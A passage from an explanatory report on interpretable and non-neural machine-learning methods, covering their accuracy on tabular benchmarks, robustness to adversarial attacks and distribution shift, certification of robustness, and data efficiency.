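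She also cites a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, which asked entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Her group instead submitted an interpretable additive model, which was as accurate as the black boxes and won a prize. However, these are Rudin's own projects, and she designs interpretable methods professionally, so the general claim needs to be tested on the broader benchmarks described below.

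### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from the Rashomon set, which contains every model that is almost as good as the best one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it by a condition on each model's error on the training data:

model's error ≤ lowest error of any model in the class + θ

The analyst picks a small margin, θ. If the best decision tree of a given depth has an error of 30 per cent and θ is 1 percentage point, the set contains all trees of that depth with an error of 31 per cent or less. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

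If many different models are almost equally good, at least one of them is probably simple. Suppose that a class contains 100,000 models, that 1 per cent of them are in the Rashomon set (the almost equally good models), and that 526 are simple. If the simple models were a random sample of the class, the chance that none of them was in the Rashomon set would be about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a per cent.

Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial, because simple models are not a random sample of complex ones. They also prove a version with more realistic assumptions: every complex model has a simple one close to it, and small changes to a model change its error only slightly. Under these assumptions, a large enough Rashomon set must contain a simple model. The assumptions are hard to check for a particular hospital's records.

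An easy test gives some indication of whether a simple model can match a complex one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey by Rudin's group, recommends running several unlike methods, such as boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression. It reports that similar scores tend to go with a large Rashomon set, meaning many different models with nearly the best accuracy, so a search for a simple model is worth the effort. Widely differing scores make that search less promising. Where a foundation model is far ahead of everything else, the argument gives little reason to expect an equally good simple model.

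Two models in a large Rashomon set can give opposite answers about the same person, even though they fit the data equally well. Rudin sees the choice of models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that agrees best with what they know. But an applicant rejected by a bank's readable model might reasonably ask why the bank did not choose another that would have accepted them.

### Explainable boosting machines

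An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that learns its curves by gradient boosting. Its formula is

g(expected outcome) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

The constant is b, each f with one number is a learned curve for a single input, and each f with two numbers is a learned surface for a pair of inputs. When the model predicts a quantity, g leaves the outcome unchanged. When it predicts a probability p, g is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the sum is.

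The training program starts with small trees that can each split on only one input. It fits a tree on age to the remaining errors, then a tree on blood pressure, and so on through the inputs, taking a very small step each time. After many cycles, it adds up all the age trees to get a single step-shaped curve for age. It then looks for the pairs of inputs that would reduce the remaining errors most, and fits surfaces for a few of them.

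An ordinary boosted tree can split on age, then on income, then on debt, so the effect of age depends on the other two inputs in ways that differ from tree to tree. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) instead learns one curve for each input and a separate term for each selected pair of inputs, so a person can make a prediction by looking up one number per curve or pair and adding them. The model cannot represent interactions between three or more inputs, or between two inputs whose pair was left out.

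### The asthma rule

A pneumonia study shows the benefit of reading such curves. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression.

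Another method learned readable rules from the same data, including the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care brought their death rate below that of other patients. The rule matched the records, but a hospital that followed it would have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that kept them alive. The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural network because they feared that the network contained similar rules that nobody could see.

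In 2015 Rich Caruana, a member of the original team, returned to the problem with colleagues. They trained an additive model with pairwise interactions, the forerunner of the EBM, on data from 14,199 patients, with 46 inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression, so it gave up no accuracy here. It also revealed the asthma rule again, and similar rules for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain.

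As an invented example, suppose the constant is −2.2, old age adds 1.1, a bad blood test adds 0.8 and asthma subtracts 0.3. The sum is −0.6, which corresponds to a 35 per cent risk. If the doctors set the asthma curve to zero, the sum rises to −0.3 and the risk to 43 per cent, while the rest of the model stays the same.

Testing on held-out patients would not have revealed the problem, because those patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care. Correcting the asthma rule can therefore only lower the measured accuracy. Finding the problem required both reading the model and knowing that the rule was medically wrong. Deleting an input's curve may also leave part of its effect in the model if a closely related input, such as an asthma drug, remains.

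Post-hoc explanations can also expose some faults of this kind. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" on some images, which identified the scanner, not the illness. She writes that even a post-hoc explanation of the black box would have made this obvious, which weakens the strictest reading of her argument. Such explanations may be good enough to find a gross fault but not to justify a single decision.

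### Optimal rule lists and sparse trees

Ordinary programs for building decision trees are greedy, meaning they never reconsider a split. They can miss patterns like the even-or-odd one in Neuralk-AI's artificial table. With only two yes-or-no columns, a tree with four leaves would classify every case of that pattern correctly, but neither column gives a greedy program a good first split. Rudin says that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy.

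An optimal method searches for the tree or rule list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

Size is the number of leaves in a tree or rules in a list. If λ is 0.01, the method adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1 per cent of the training cases.

Checking every candidate would take too long, because 100 possible conditions give about nine billion ordered lists of five. The algorithm instead uses bounds to discard many lists at once. It builds each list from the top down, and later rules cannot change the prediction for a case that an earlier rule has caught. If the best list so far has three rules and an error of 30 per cent, its total is 0.33, including a penalty of 0.01 per rule. If two opening rules misclassify 32 per cent of all cases, every list that begins with them totals at least 0.34. The algorithm can therefore reject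 all 912,576 five-rule lists with that opening without checking them.

Another bound applies to single leaves. Splitting a leaf adds at least λ to the total and can remove at most the errors the leaf already makes. If a leaf misclassifies 0.8 per cent of all cases and λ is 1 per cent, no further split of that leaf can lower the total. When the search ends, the algorithm has proved that no smaller total exists.

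CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin and colleagues developed, finds optimal rule lists in this way. In under a minute it found the following list for predicting whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
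3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward County data. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid also found similar accuracy with a linear model that used only age and the number of prior convictions. It was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS.

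The comparison is weak evidence about deep learning, because COMPAS is not a neural network. Experts designed it by hand, and according to Rudin its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison does show that courts paid for a secret formula with more than 130 inputs and got no more accuracy than four lines of text provide. Both methods are wrong about one defendant in three, and when outcomes are this hard to predict, many different models can be about equally accurate.

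### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches for a formula by combining building blocks that the user chooses, such as +, ×, exp and sin. PySR, a widely used program for this, keeps several populations of formulas. It repeatedly picks good ones, changes a part at random or swaps parts between two of them, adjusts the constants to fit the data, and drops weak formulas.

The program records the most accurate formula of each size and then must choose one. For example, the data might be the distances a stone has fallen after various times t, with size measured by the number of symbols.

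| Formula | Size | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| constant × t | 3 | 4.00 |
| 4.9 × t × t | 5 | 0.10 |
| 4.9 × t × t plus small extra terms | 11 | 0.09 |

PySR's usual rule scores each step by how much the logarithm of the error falls per added symbol. From size 3 to size 5 the score is ln(4.00 / 0.10) / 2, or about 1.8. From size 5 to size 11 it is ln(0.10 / 0.09) / 6, or about 0.02. The program therefore picks the middle formula, which is the law of falling bodies. A formula like this can also predict well beyond the range of the data if the search has found the right one.

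### What the benchmarks found

*A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of interpretable methods. It covers 137 public datasets where the task is to predict a number and 79 where the answer is yes or no. The researchers tested nine methods on the first group and seven on the second, with four methods appearing in both. They tried up to 50 settings for each method on each split of the data, and ran every method on a single processor core.

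In predicting numbers, EBMs came first by a clear margin. Symbolic regression, linear regression with added squares and products of the inputs, and a neural additive model called IGANN formed a second group. Plain linear models, single decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods did worst. On yes-or-no tasks, EBMs again had the best average rank, but the other methods overlapped so much that no property of a dataset reliably predicted which would do best.

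Billa and colleagues also tested the methods on outcomes in a range missing from the training data. They sorted each dataset by the value to be predicted, removed one quarter of the range, trained on the rest and tested on the removed quarter. They repeated this for each quarter, so two of the four tests required predictions above or below anything in the training data. Ordinary linear regression and single decision trees fell in the rankings, while the ranking rose for lasso, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients and sets many of them to zero. Symbolic regression did relatively worse on small datasets in this test than with random splits, so a readable formula did not guarantee good extrapolation. The rankings do not show whether even the best method predicted the missing quarter well.

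Optimal sparse trees were about as accurate as ordinary decision trees and considerably smaller, but took about a hundred times longer to train. Symbolic regression always used its full 300-second time limit, and tripling the limit on ten large datasets made almost no difference. Its formulas stayed short regardless of the amount of data, probably because the penalty on size ruled out the more detailed formulas that large datasets can support.

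Billa and colleagues did not test any black box. They cite Kruschel and colleagues, who in 2025 compared black boxes with interpretable models on 20 datasets. Black boxes did best on 14, usually by a small margin over the strongest additive models. That result could be due to chance (sign test, p = 0.12).

TabArena gives a stronger comparison. Erickson and colleagues included EBMs from the start, tried 200 random settings for them, as they did for the other tunable methods, and took the range of settings from the EBM's developers. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a new foundation model, reproduces the full leaderboard as of October 2026. The table shows the best entry for each method.

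| Method | Interpretable | Elo, all 51 datasets | Elo, 13 datasets with numerical targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 2,395 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 1,411 | 1,515 |
| EBM | Yes | 1,254 | 1,150 |
| Random forest | No | 1,173 | 1,183 |
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 435 |

The 156-point gap means that LightGBM should win about 71 per cent of comparisons with the EBM. According to Prior Labs, TabArena also calculates, for each dataset, the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than that of the method in question. The average is 21 per cent for the EBM, 17 for LightGBM and 4 for Kumo-Tabular, which implies that the EBM's errors are roughly 4 per cent larger than LightGBM's and 20 per cent larger than Kumo-Tabular's. On a yes-or-no task where LightGBM had an AUC of 0.850, the EBM would have about 0.843 and Kumo-Tabular about 0.870.

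Much of LightGBM's lead comes from tuning. With default settings it scores 1,184, slightly below the EBM's 1,192, although CatBoost scores 1,361 with its defaults. An analyst who compares an EBM with an untuned LightGBM may therefore conclude that interpretability does not reduce accuracy. The loss is clearer on numerical targets, where LightGBM should win about 89 per cent of comparisons with the EBM.

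The best EBM entry is also harder to read than a single EBM, because it is an ensemble. The best single setting scored 1,220.

How much accuracy is lost depends on which interpretable model a team uses. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and runs from 0 to 1. XGBoost beat every interpretable model on six of the seven. Logistic regression was within 0.04 of XGBoost on three datasets but far behind on others, scoring 0.358 against 0.974 on one. A single decision tree scored 0.932 on that same dataset. The only interpretable rivals were logistic regression and single trees, so the comparison did not include an EBM. Rudin had already objected to comparisons of this sort, asking whether it was fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Weak interpretable baselines can exaggerate the accuracy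 lost by choosing an interpretable model.

### Images, text and missing features

All of these comparisons use tables whose columns already mean something. A single pixel in an image has no meaning of its own, so an additive model with one curve per pixel could not recognise a cat that had moved a little to the left. Text poses the same difficulty, since the effect of a word depends on the words around it. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, and nobody has built a short rule list that can hold a conversation or translate a novel.

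Interpretable models therefore depend on people to supply good features. In Rudin's electricity project, the team had to turn trouble tickets and cable accounts from as far back as the 1890s into usable features. If experts can do this, a simple model may be enough. If nobody knows which features matter, a network that learns its own has an advantage that searching for short rules can't remove.

Competitions that reward only accuracy also favour black boxes. Erickson and colleagues note that combining many models gives the best scores on most datasets, as contests on the website Kaggle show. In 2009 the winners of the million-dollar Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings blended hundreds of predictors. Netflix later said it had not put the full winning system into service because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. Contest scores measure accuracy but not what an organisation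 pays for maintenance, checking and errors.

Some critics think accuracy should determine which model is used, even in medicine. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, a review, says that many interesting real-world problems are beyond interpretable models. It cites Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. The principle is sound, but the pneumonia case shows how hard it is to apply. The neural network had the best test score but could still have led to worse outcomes, because its predictions would have changed who received care. Only a trial in which doctors used the model could have measured those outcomes.

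### Do people understand interpretable models?

Rudin's argument depends on people being able to use what they read. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants, published in 2021. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model had either two or eight inputs, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions.

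People who saw the small model with its coefficients were better at predicting its output for a new apartment, but they did not follow its advice any more closely when the advice was good. When the model was badly wrong, as it was for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, they were worse at noticing and correcting the mistake than people who could not see the coefficients. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd features.

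The participants were members of the public judging one apartment at a time, whereas Caruana's colleagues were specialists who examined a whole model before anyone used it. The two findings are compatible and suggest that interpretability is more useful to an expert who audits a model than to a busy clerk who receives its predictions. However, the pneumonia study is a single case, not a controlled experiment.

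It is also unclear which models count as interpretable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued that linear models, rules and trees are not inherently interpretable, because a very deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He distinguished models that a person can work through from start to finish, models whose separate parts each make sense, and models whose training procedure people understand.

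Billa and colleagues use similar categories. A short rule list belongs in the first. An EBM belongs in the second, because a doctor can study the curve for age but cannot keep 46 curves in mind. Nearest-neighbour methods are transparent only in that anyone can see how they reach an answer. Billa and colleagues limited single trees to six levels to keep them readable, though a tree of that depth can still have 64 leaves. They did not try to measure interpretability across different kinds of model, because no accepted measure exists. Kruschel and colleagues used a formula that gave decision trees a low score, although most people consider such trees easy to read.

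*No silver bullet* adds that interpretable models themselves need explaining, and that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition. One difficulty is that the path through a tree or list can include conditions that make no difference to the prediction. For example, the Broward County list classifies a 40-year-old man with five prior offences only after checking that he is not 18 to 20, and not 21 to 23 with two or three offences. But anyone with more than three offences gets the same prediction at any age, so "more than three prior offences" is the whole reason for his. A reader can work this out when the list has three rules, but would need a program if it had sixty.

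### Neural networks that are easier to read

Other researchers try to make neural networks themselves more readable. In image recognition, some networks compare parts of a photograph with stored examples, such as the head of a blue jay, and add up the similarities. Rudin reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they are based on. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a similar method for tables, which shows how much each training row contributed to a prediction. On 55 datasets, its accuracy was within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable version without this feature. In both cases only the last step is readable, because a deep network still determines which examples count as similar.

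OpenAI went further in 2025 by training small transformers in which almost all the weights were zero. For simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string in a Python program, researchers could trace the few connections the model used. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks of similar ability. The sparse networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and they were far less capable than the models OpenAI sells.

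## Are the alternatives more robust than neural networks?

No family of alternatives is generally more robust than neural networks. Attackers can easily fool tree ensembles. The methods that do best on data like their training data usually still do best when the data change. There is some evidence that kernel methods withstand large alterations to small images better than ordinarily trained networks, at least under the attacks tried so far.

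### Three meanings of robustness

Calling a model "robust" can mean three different things. The model may resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make it fail. It may stay accurate under distribution shift, when new data differ from the training data for reasons other than an attack. Or it may tolerate noisy or missing inputs, such as a mistyped age or a blank field in a single record.

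A model can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a prediction is the sum of 100 effects, and a slight change to the input can move each effect by 0.01. Random noise moves some up and others down, so the total typically changes by about 0.1 (0.01 × √100). An attacker who moves them all in the same direction changes the total by 1. Vicarious tested its Recursive Cortical Network on letters with altered spacing, and AXIOM's developers changed the appearance of their games, but neither test measured resistance to deliberate attacks.

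### Why a smaller drop is not a better result

Researchers often measure robustness by how far a score falls. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), for example, uses this formula when columns change or go missing:

robustness = (score after the change − score before) / score before

Suppose model A falls from 95 to 85 per cent accuracy and model B from 88 to 84. A is still right more often after the change, but its relative drop is 10.5 per cent and B's is 4.5 per cent, which makes B look more robust. A program that always gives the same answer can have no drop at all.

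The same thing happens with real data. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, compared an additive model built from smooth curves with LightGBM, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. On house-price data, the additive model's score dropped less than LightGBM's under a data shift but still ended lower: it fell from 0.810 to 0.568, while LightGBM's fell from 0.839 to 0.573.

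A small drop still helps someone who has only the laboratory score and wants to know how far to trust it. It can also matter if conditions change more in use than they did in the test. If each model in the first example lost as much again, A would score 75 per cent and B 80.

### Why trees and nearest neighbours are vulnerable

A decision tree changes its answer abruptly at each threshold. If a lender's tree asks whether income is at least 30,000, applicants with 30,010 and 29,990 take different branches. To attack an ensemble of trees, an attacker looks for several input values that lie just beside a threshold and nudges each one in the direction that lowers the ensemble's score. An ensemble of 200 trees with eight levels of questions can contain 51,000 thresholds, or about 65 for every pixel of a 784-pixel picture.

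*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) measured robustness by computing the smallest change that would make each model misread a handwritten digit. They compared boosted trees and random forests with logistic regression, a kernel method, a three-layer neural network and another small network. The tree ensembles were about as accurate as the others but consistently the easiest to fool.

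Nearest-neighbour methods have the same weakness for a geometric reason. Suppose a picture is at distance 6 from its closest stored example, which has the right label, and at distance 6.5 from an example with a wrong label, and the two examples are 8 apart. The shortest move that makes the wrong example the closer of the two is

(6.5² − 6²) / (2 × 8) ≈ 0.39

If that move is spread evenly over 784 pixels, each changes by 0.39 / √784, or about 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is between three and four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image, which a person would hardly notice.

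Tiny changes in the input can also reverse a model's answer without an attacker. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran an existing checking tool on a published tree ensemble and found 258 such cases around 2,200 test points. A reversal is not always a mistake, and in 35 of the cases nearby training examples did have different labels. In 137, the nearby examples all agreed, so nothing in the data supported the reversal. The remaining 86 had no nearby pairs to compare.

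Chandra and colleagues also trained XGBoost to predict whether a breast lump was malignant. For one combination of inputs, a slight rise in the number of dents in the cell outlines made the predicted risk drop sharply, and a further slight rise brought it back up. More dents usually indicate cancer, and three oncologists confirmed that the dip was an anomaly.

### Training trees to resist attack

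Kantchelian and colleagues hardened their boosted trees by adding more than 11 million deceptive examples during training. The hardened model lost no accuracy and became the most robust in their comparison. But *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that this protected only against large changes to a few pixels. The hardened trees were easier to fool than ordinary ones with small changes spread over many pixels.

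Chen and colleagues changed how a decision tree chooses its splits. An ordinary program picks the split that best separates the training examples as they are. Theirs picks the split with the best worst-case result when an attacker can move every example by a set amount. In their ten-point example, one split classifies eight points correctly, but all ten lie so close to the threshold that an attacker could make every answer wrong. Another split classifies only seven correctly, but those seven stay correct under attack.

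On images of digits and clothes, fooling their trees took much larger changes than fooling ordinary boosted trees, which failed after changes that looked like faint noise. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) also built attacks into the training of trees, and reported ensembles that were accurate and nearly insensitive to attack on three datasets. Trees can therefore be made more robust, as neural networks can, but the protection comes from this training and applies to the kinds of change used in it.

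### Attacks designed for the method under test

The usual attack on a neural network uses the slopes that also drive its training. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and moves the input:

new input = old input + small step in the direction that increases the error

The attack repeats this many times while keeping the total change within a limit. It does not work against a tree ensemble because a tree's output is flat between thresholds, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and the attack never changes the input. A tester who relied on this attack alone would wrongly record perfect robustness for the models that Kantchelian and colleagues found easiest to fool.

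A similar effect misled researchers who were trying to protect neural networks. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on gradient masking, which makes the slopes useless to an attacker without removing the weakness. Using attacks that worked around the masking, they defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen of the later defences they examined, even though the inventors had already tried to design suitable attacks. In 2025 a team including Carlini and Tramèr got around twelve defences of language models, most of them in more than 90 per cent of attempts.

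A robustness score therefore depends on the attack as well as the model. If nobody has tried to attack an alternative, its robustness is as uncertain as that of those defences before their critics examined them. Testers should design attacks that target whatever the method relies on. They can attack a nearest-neighbour method by moving an input towards a stored example with a different label, and a decision tree by searching its thresholds for a change that alters the prediction. They can attack a probabilistic program by altering observations until a false explanation becomes the most probable one.

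### Kernel methods in 2026

The main recent claim that an alternative is naturally more robust concerns kernel methods. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with neural networks, mostly on small greyscale images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three models without special training when an attacker may change every pixel by up to 12 or 20 of the 255 brightness steps.

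| Pictures | Model | Unaltered | Up to 12 steps | Up to 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | Large convolutional network | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clothes | Small convolutional network | 90.5 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| Clothes | Kernel method | 90.3 | 51.7 | 30.4 |
| Japanese characters | Large convolutional network | 98.6 | 84.2 | 30.7 |
| Japanese characters | Small convolutional network | 95.5 | 80.2 | 57.6 |
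| Japanese characters | Kernel method | 92.6 | 82.5 | 69.5 |

On the clothes, the kernel method is far ahead under both attacks. On the Japanese characters, which model is more robust depends on how much the attacker may change. The large network is still slightly ahead at 12 steps, although it has lost more points, and is far behind at 20.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks were developed for neural networks and might overestimate the robustness of kernel methods, though they think this unlikely. They checked for gradient masking with a second attack that uses only the model's outputs. It was weaker than the gradient-based attack on most kernel methods, which is evidence against masking. But it showed that one variant, a fast approximation based on random features, got its high scores largely because its gradients were useless to the attacker.

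This check is limited because the second attack also estimates slopes, by comparing outputs for slightly different inputs, so a nearly flat output would defeat it too. With changes of up to 40 steps on the Japanese characters, one kernel method still answered 73.4 per cent correctly, while two others with the same type of kernel but a different measure of training error answered 12.5 and 16.2 per cent correctly. The difference may be real, but it could also come from the attack failing on the first method, so this result in particular needs a tougher test. None of the attacks used the stored training examples, which are the obvious target in a kernel method.

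The comparison also covers only tasks that kernel methods can do well. On pairs of classes from a set of colour photographs, the small convolutional network resisted attacks on every pixel better than the kernel methods. Yadav and colleagues also tested kernel methods and a neural network on three tabular datasets, but they did not test tree ensembles. Their evidence therefore suggests that kernel methods are more robust than ordinarily trained networks on simple images, though a better attack could change that.

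### Accuracy under distribution shift

TableShift, which Josh Gardner, Zoran Popović and Ludwig Schmidt released in 2023, consists of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from fields such as health, finance and education. Each task has a real difference between the training data and part of the test data. Across tree-based models, neural networks and methods designed for robustness, accuracy on the shifted data rose roughly linearly with accuracy on data like the training data. The methods designed for robustness could reduce the drop in accuracy between the two, but they were less accurate on data like the training data. Drops tended to be larger where the proportion of "yes" answers had changed.

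The pattern also holds for tabular foundation models. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of them on three TableShift tasks. In one, the models learned to predict whether Americans outside the South would vote and then made predictions for Southerners. Models with higher AUC on familiar data tended to have higher AUC on shifted data, and no model was a consistent exception. The largest drops in AUC, up to 0.060, came in predicting which children had high blood lead levels when household poverty differed between the training and test data.

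Loza and colleagues also grouped the models by type of training data, and the group with the smallest typical drop in score had the lowest median score on shifted data. One exception to the general trend was a task about repaying home loans, where two versions of TabICL had middling scores on familiar data and the best scores on shifted data. The study did not include trees, so it does not show whether foundation models keep their lead over them on shifted data. In *Beyond IID*, that lead often disappeared when the test rows came from new groups.

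Explainable boosting machines, symbolic regression and IGANN remained the best-performing interpretable models when Billa and colleagues tested them on a range of outcome values missing from the training data.

The additive model that Dimitriadis and colleagues tested is the strongest recent candidate for an exception, and it has a plausible advantage on unfamiliar combinations of inputs. If the training data contain old patients and patients with low blood pressure, but no old patients with low blood pressure, an additive model has still learned a curve for age and a curve for blood pressure, and can add them up. To test this, the researchers used an evolutionary search to find a connected region of each table that a simple learner trained on the remaining rows would predict badly. They then trained both models on the remaining rows and tested them on that region.

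The additive model had a smaller drop than LightGBM on 18 of 22 tables (sign test, p = 0.004). It had the higher final score on only 16, which narrowly misses significance (p = 0.052). The researchers selected these 22 tables from 40. They list 12 that they excluded because both models did worse than predicting the average, and LightGBM did less badly on 8 of those. On one table of computer activity, the additive model's R² was −232 and LightGBM's was −5.5. Over all 40 tables, the additive model had the higher shifted score on 22 and LightGBM on 18, so there is no clear winner. Neither model is a deep network, so the comparison could not have shown an advantage over deep learning.

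A model's accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to its accuracy on new data if the model relies on a relationship that later disappears. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records, for example, would have disappeared if hospitals had stopped giving patients with asthma intensive care.

### Noisy and missing inputs

Some alternatives handle missing values more easily than neural networks do. An additive model loses only the term for the missing input, and XGBoost has a default branch for missing values. An ordinary neural network needs a number for every input, so an engineer has to fill the gap, often with the column's average. The alternatives are more convenient in this respect, but their predictions are not necessarily better. *TabFSBench* (2025), a benchmark that removes or alters columns after training, found that models that did well with complete data also tended to do well with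 damaged data. Performance fell roughly in proportion to the importance of the affected columns.

### What can be proved

An attack can show that a model is fragile, but a failed attack does not show that it is robust. A certificate shows robustness by proving that no change below a stated size can alter the answer. The triangle inequality gives a simple certificate for nearest neighbours. In the earlier example, the distances were 6 and 6.5, so no move shorter than (6.5 − 6) / 2 = 0.25 can change the answer. The attack changed it with a move of about 0.39, so the smallest move that changes the answer is between 0.25 and about 0.39.

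A single decision tree is also easy to certify. Each leaf covers a box of possible inputs, so a program can measure the distance from an input to the nearest box with a different prediction. This works even for very large trees. An ensemble is much harder to certify because its prediction depends on which leaf the input reaches in each tree. An ensemble of 100 trees with 256 leaves each has about 10²⁴¹ combinations of leaves, although most are impossible because their boxes do not overlap.

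Kantchelian and colleagues handled this by translating the ensemble into a set of equations and inequalities, with a variable for every yes-or-no test and every leaf. The constraints keep the tests consistent (an income below 20,000 is also below 30,000), allow one active leaf per tree, and require the total of the active leaves' values to cross the decision threshold. A solver then finds the smallest change to the input that satisfies all the constraints, which certifies that no smaller change can work.

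They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Their proof turns any instance of a standard logic puzzle into an ensemble with one tree for each clause of the puzzle. The ensemble's total can be positive only if the puzzle has a solution.

Many practical cases are easier than the worst case. Chandra and colleagues could usually search ensembles of up to 1,000 trees with eight levels and hundreds of columns in about an hour and a half. They were looking for abrupt dips and peaks anywhere in the input space, which is a different task from certifying a particular input, so the time is only a rough guide. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that provable guarantees often scale poorly to tables with many columns of mixed types. In 2023, Stefano Calzavara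 and colleagues had already proposed a way around this problem. They trained ensembles in which different trees' thresholds on the same column lie far apart, so that a small change to a column can affect only one tree. A program can then analyse the trees separately and certify the ensemble quickly.

Exact certification of a neural network runs into a similar explosion in the number of cases. Many units output zero until their input reaches a threshold, after which their output rises in a straight line. If an allowed change to the network's input could push k units across their thresholds, there are up to 2ᵏ cases to check. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units, and some of the proofs took hours or days. Two years later Vincent Tjeng and colleagues certified networks with more than 100,000 units, but only because training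 had left very few units that a small change could switch. The limit depends more on the number of units that could switch than on total size, and large networks trained in the ordinary way have far too many to certify exactly.

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the model. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 how to certify a classifier by adding random noise to many copies of an input and taking the most common answer. If that answer has probability p, above one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change within a distance of

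σ × z(p)

where z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve below which a share p of the values lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the distance is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. In practice a program estimates p from samples, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and certifying one picture can take 100,000 runs of the model.

The method works for any classifier, including tree ensembles and kernel methods, so it gives the alternatives no special advantage. It also scales to very large networks. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues used it to certify 71 per cent of answers on ImageNet within a distance of 0.5, with two networks that together had more than 800 million weights. But a distance of 0.5, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 numbers in an ImageNet picture of the usual size, changes each number by only about a third of one brightness step. The certificate also does not cover a rotated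 picture, a different camera or a new kind of object.

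## Do the alternatives need less data and less computation?

Methods with the right assumptions built in often need less data than a neural network trained from scratch. This advantage tends to shrink as data accumulate, and pretrained networks now have much of it. Some alternatives also use far less computation, but how much less depends on which computation people count.

### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a method's error on new cases against the number of training examples. As Viering and Loog (2021) explain in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a formula with three constants fits many of these curves well:

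error = floor + a / nᵇ

Here n is the number of examples and the floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The constants a and b determine how much extra error the method starts with and how quickly that error shrinks. Suppose two methods have these curves:

hand-designed method: error = 0.12 + 0.5/√n

flexible method: error = 0.02 + 3/√n

The hand-designed method has a strong inductive bias, so it needs only a few examples. However, its assumptions are slightly wrong, and more data can't correct them. The flexible method assumes less, so it needs many examples to rule out bad answers, but it can eventually get much closer to the truth. The curves cross at n = 625, where 2.5/√n = 0.10.

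| Training examples | Hand-designed method | Flexible method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 625 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 0.05 |

A claim that one method needs "four times less data" than another depends on the accuracy required. To reach an error of 0.17, the hand-designed method needs 100 examples and the flexible one 400. To reach 0.13, the hand-designed method needs 2,500 and the flexible one about 744, and the hand-designed method never reaches 0.10, however many examples it has.

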